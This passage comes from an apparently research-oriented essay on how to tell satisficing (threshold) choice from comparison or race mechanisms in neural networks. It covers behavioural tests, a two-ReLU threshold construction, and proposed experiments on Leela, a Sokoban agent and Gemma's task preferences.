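The most distinctive prediction of satisficing is that improving an option can get it chosen even if it doesn't become the best. With the earlier options worth 6, 9 and 12 and a threshold of 8, a satisficer chooses the 9. If the first option improves to 8.5, the satisficer will switch to it, although it is still the worst of the three. Improving the third option from 12 to 100 would not change its choice. A system that compares all three would choose the third option in every case.

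Caplin and Dean also predict that when the order of search varies at random, choices should be random if all the options are above the threshold but consistent if all are below it. In the second case, the person examines every option and takes the best. With a threshold of 8, someone choosing between 9 and 12 should take each about half the time, yet always prefer 7 to 6. Noisy comparison predicts more mistakes between 6 and 7 than between 9 and 12, because 6 and 7 are closer in value.

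### When behaviour is not enough

These tests require the experimenter to know the value the system assigns to each option and the order in which it evaluates them, and both are usually unknown for a trained network. A threshold can also be so high that no option reaches it, in which case the system evaluates every option and selects the best, just as a system that compares alternatives would.

Timing helps even less to distinguish a race from mutual inhibition, because Leela runs all of its layers for every position and so takes as long over a close decision as an easy one. A race could still take place across layers, with an early layer settling the choice as soon as one option reached the bound. To test this, an investigator would have to measure the scores at each layer and check whether Leela plays the first move to reach some level. In the puzzles used by Sandmann and colleagues, the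 move that ranked first in the middle layers often lost its lead later, which is some evidence against a simple race of this kind. But those rankings came from the logit lens, which may not measure the quantities that are racing.

A language model that writes out several candidate plans before it answers reveals an order, so Dean's test would apply. The test would check whether the model usually chooses the last plan it wrote. The result would describe only the written procedure, because the model may have favoured one plan before writing any of them.

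### Thresholds and races inside a network

A network can apply a threshold θ to a score s with two rectifier units:

accept = ReLU(k(s − θ)) − ReLU(k(s − θ) − 1)

The accept signal is 0 for any score below the threshold θ and 1 for any score at least 1/k above it. To take only the first acceptable option, the network can subtract the accept signals of all earlier options from each option's own and apply another rectifier. For scores of 6, 9 and 12 with θ = 8 and k = 10, the accept signals are 0, 1 and 1. These steps change them to 0, 1 and 0, so the network takes the second option. This method would suit a list of answers in a language model, where each position can read from the positions before it. It resembles the scheme that Lieberum and colleagues considered for Chinchilla, in which a letter gets no attention if the right answer has already appeared.

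In such a network, suppression runs only from earlier options to later ones, and an option that barely clears the threshold suppresses the later ones as strongly as an excellent option would. An investigator who found the negative weights that produce this suppression could easily mistake them for mutual inhibition.

The threshold network would also pass the third of the four tests. When the investigator raises the first option's score from 6, the network chooses that option at just above 8, even though its score hasn't overtaken the favourite's. The investigator therefore has to repeat the experiment with favourites that have different scores. If the favourite scores 9 in one case and 11 in another, a comparing network will switch at 9 and 11, while a threshold network will switch at the same score both times.

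Training is unlikely to produce a rule like this in a network that processes all the options anyway. Satisficing saves the computation needed to evaluate further options, but a transformer that reads four listed answers has processed all four before it chooses. A threshold seems more likely where evaluating more options takes extra steps, as in a recurrent network or a model that writes out its candidates. It could also appear where one response is a safe default. Jenner suggests that a chess network might follow one promising line and otherwise play a "safe" move, which would be a threshold rule with a single candidate.

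The best evidence for a race in a trained network comes from the Sokoban agent, in which the first route to connect a box to a target can be selected even if it is longer. However, the winning route suppresses its rival, so the race is not independent.

The closest result on thresholds comes from Gilg and colleagues, who found that lowering a harmless task's score changed Gemma's choice but raising it had little effect. A model that accepts any task above a threshold would behave this way, because two harmless tasks would both already be acceptable. But such a model should choose between them by the order in which they appear, and the fitted utilities suggest that Gemma's preferences are more finely graded than that. Gilg and colleagues did not test for a threshold, but their method would allow it. An experimenter could pair one disliked task with several others that Gemma rates low to different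 degrees, and raise the first task's score until Gemma chooses it. If the score at which Gemma switches rises with the other task's score, Gemma is comparing the two.
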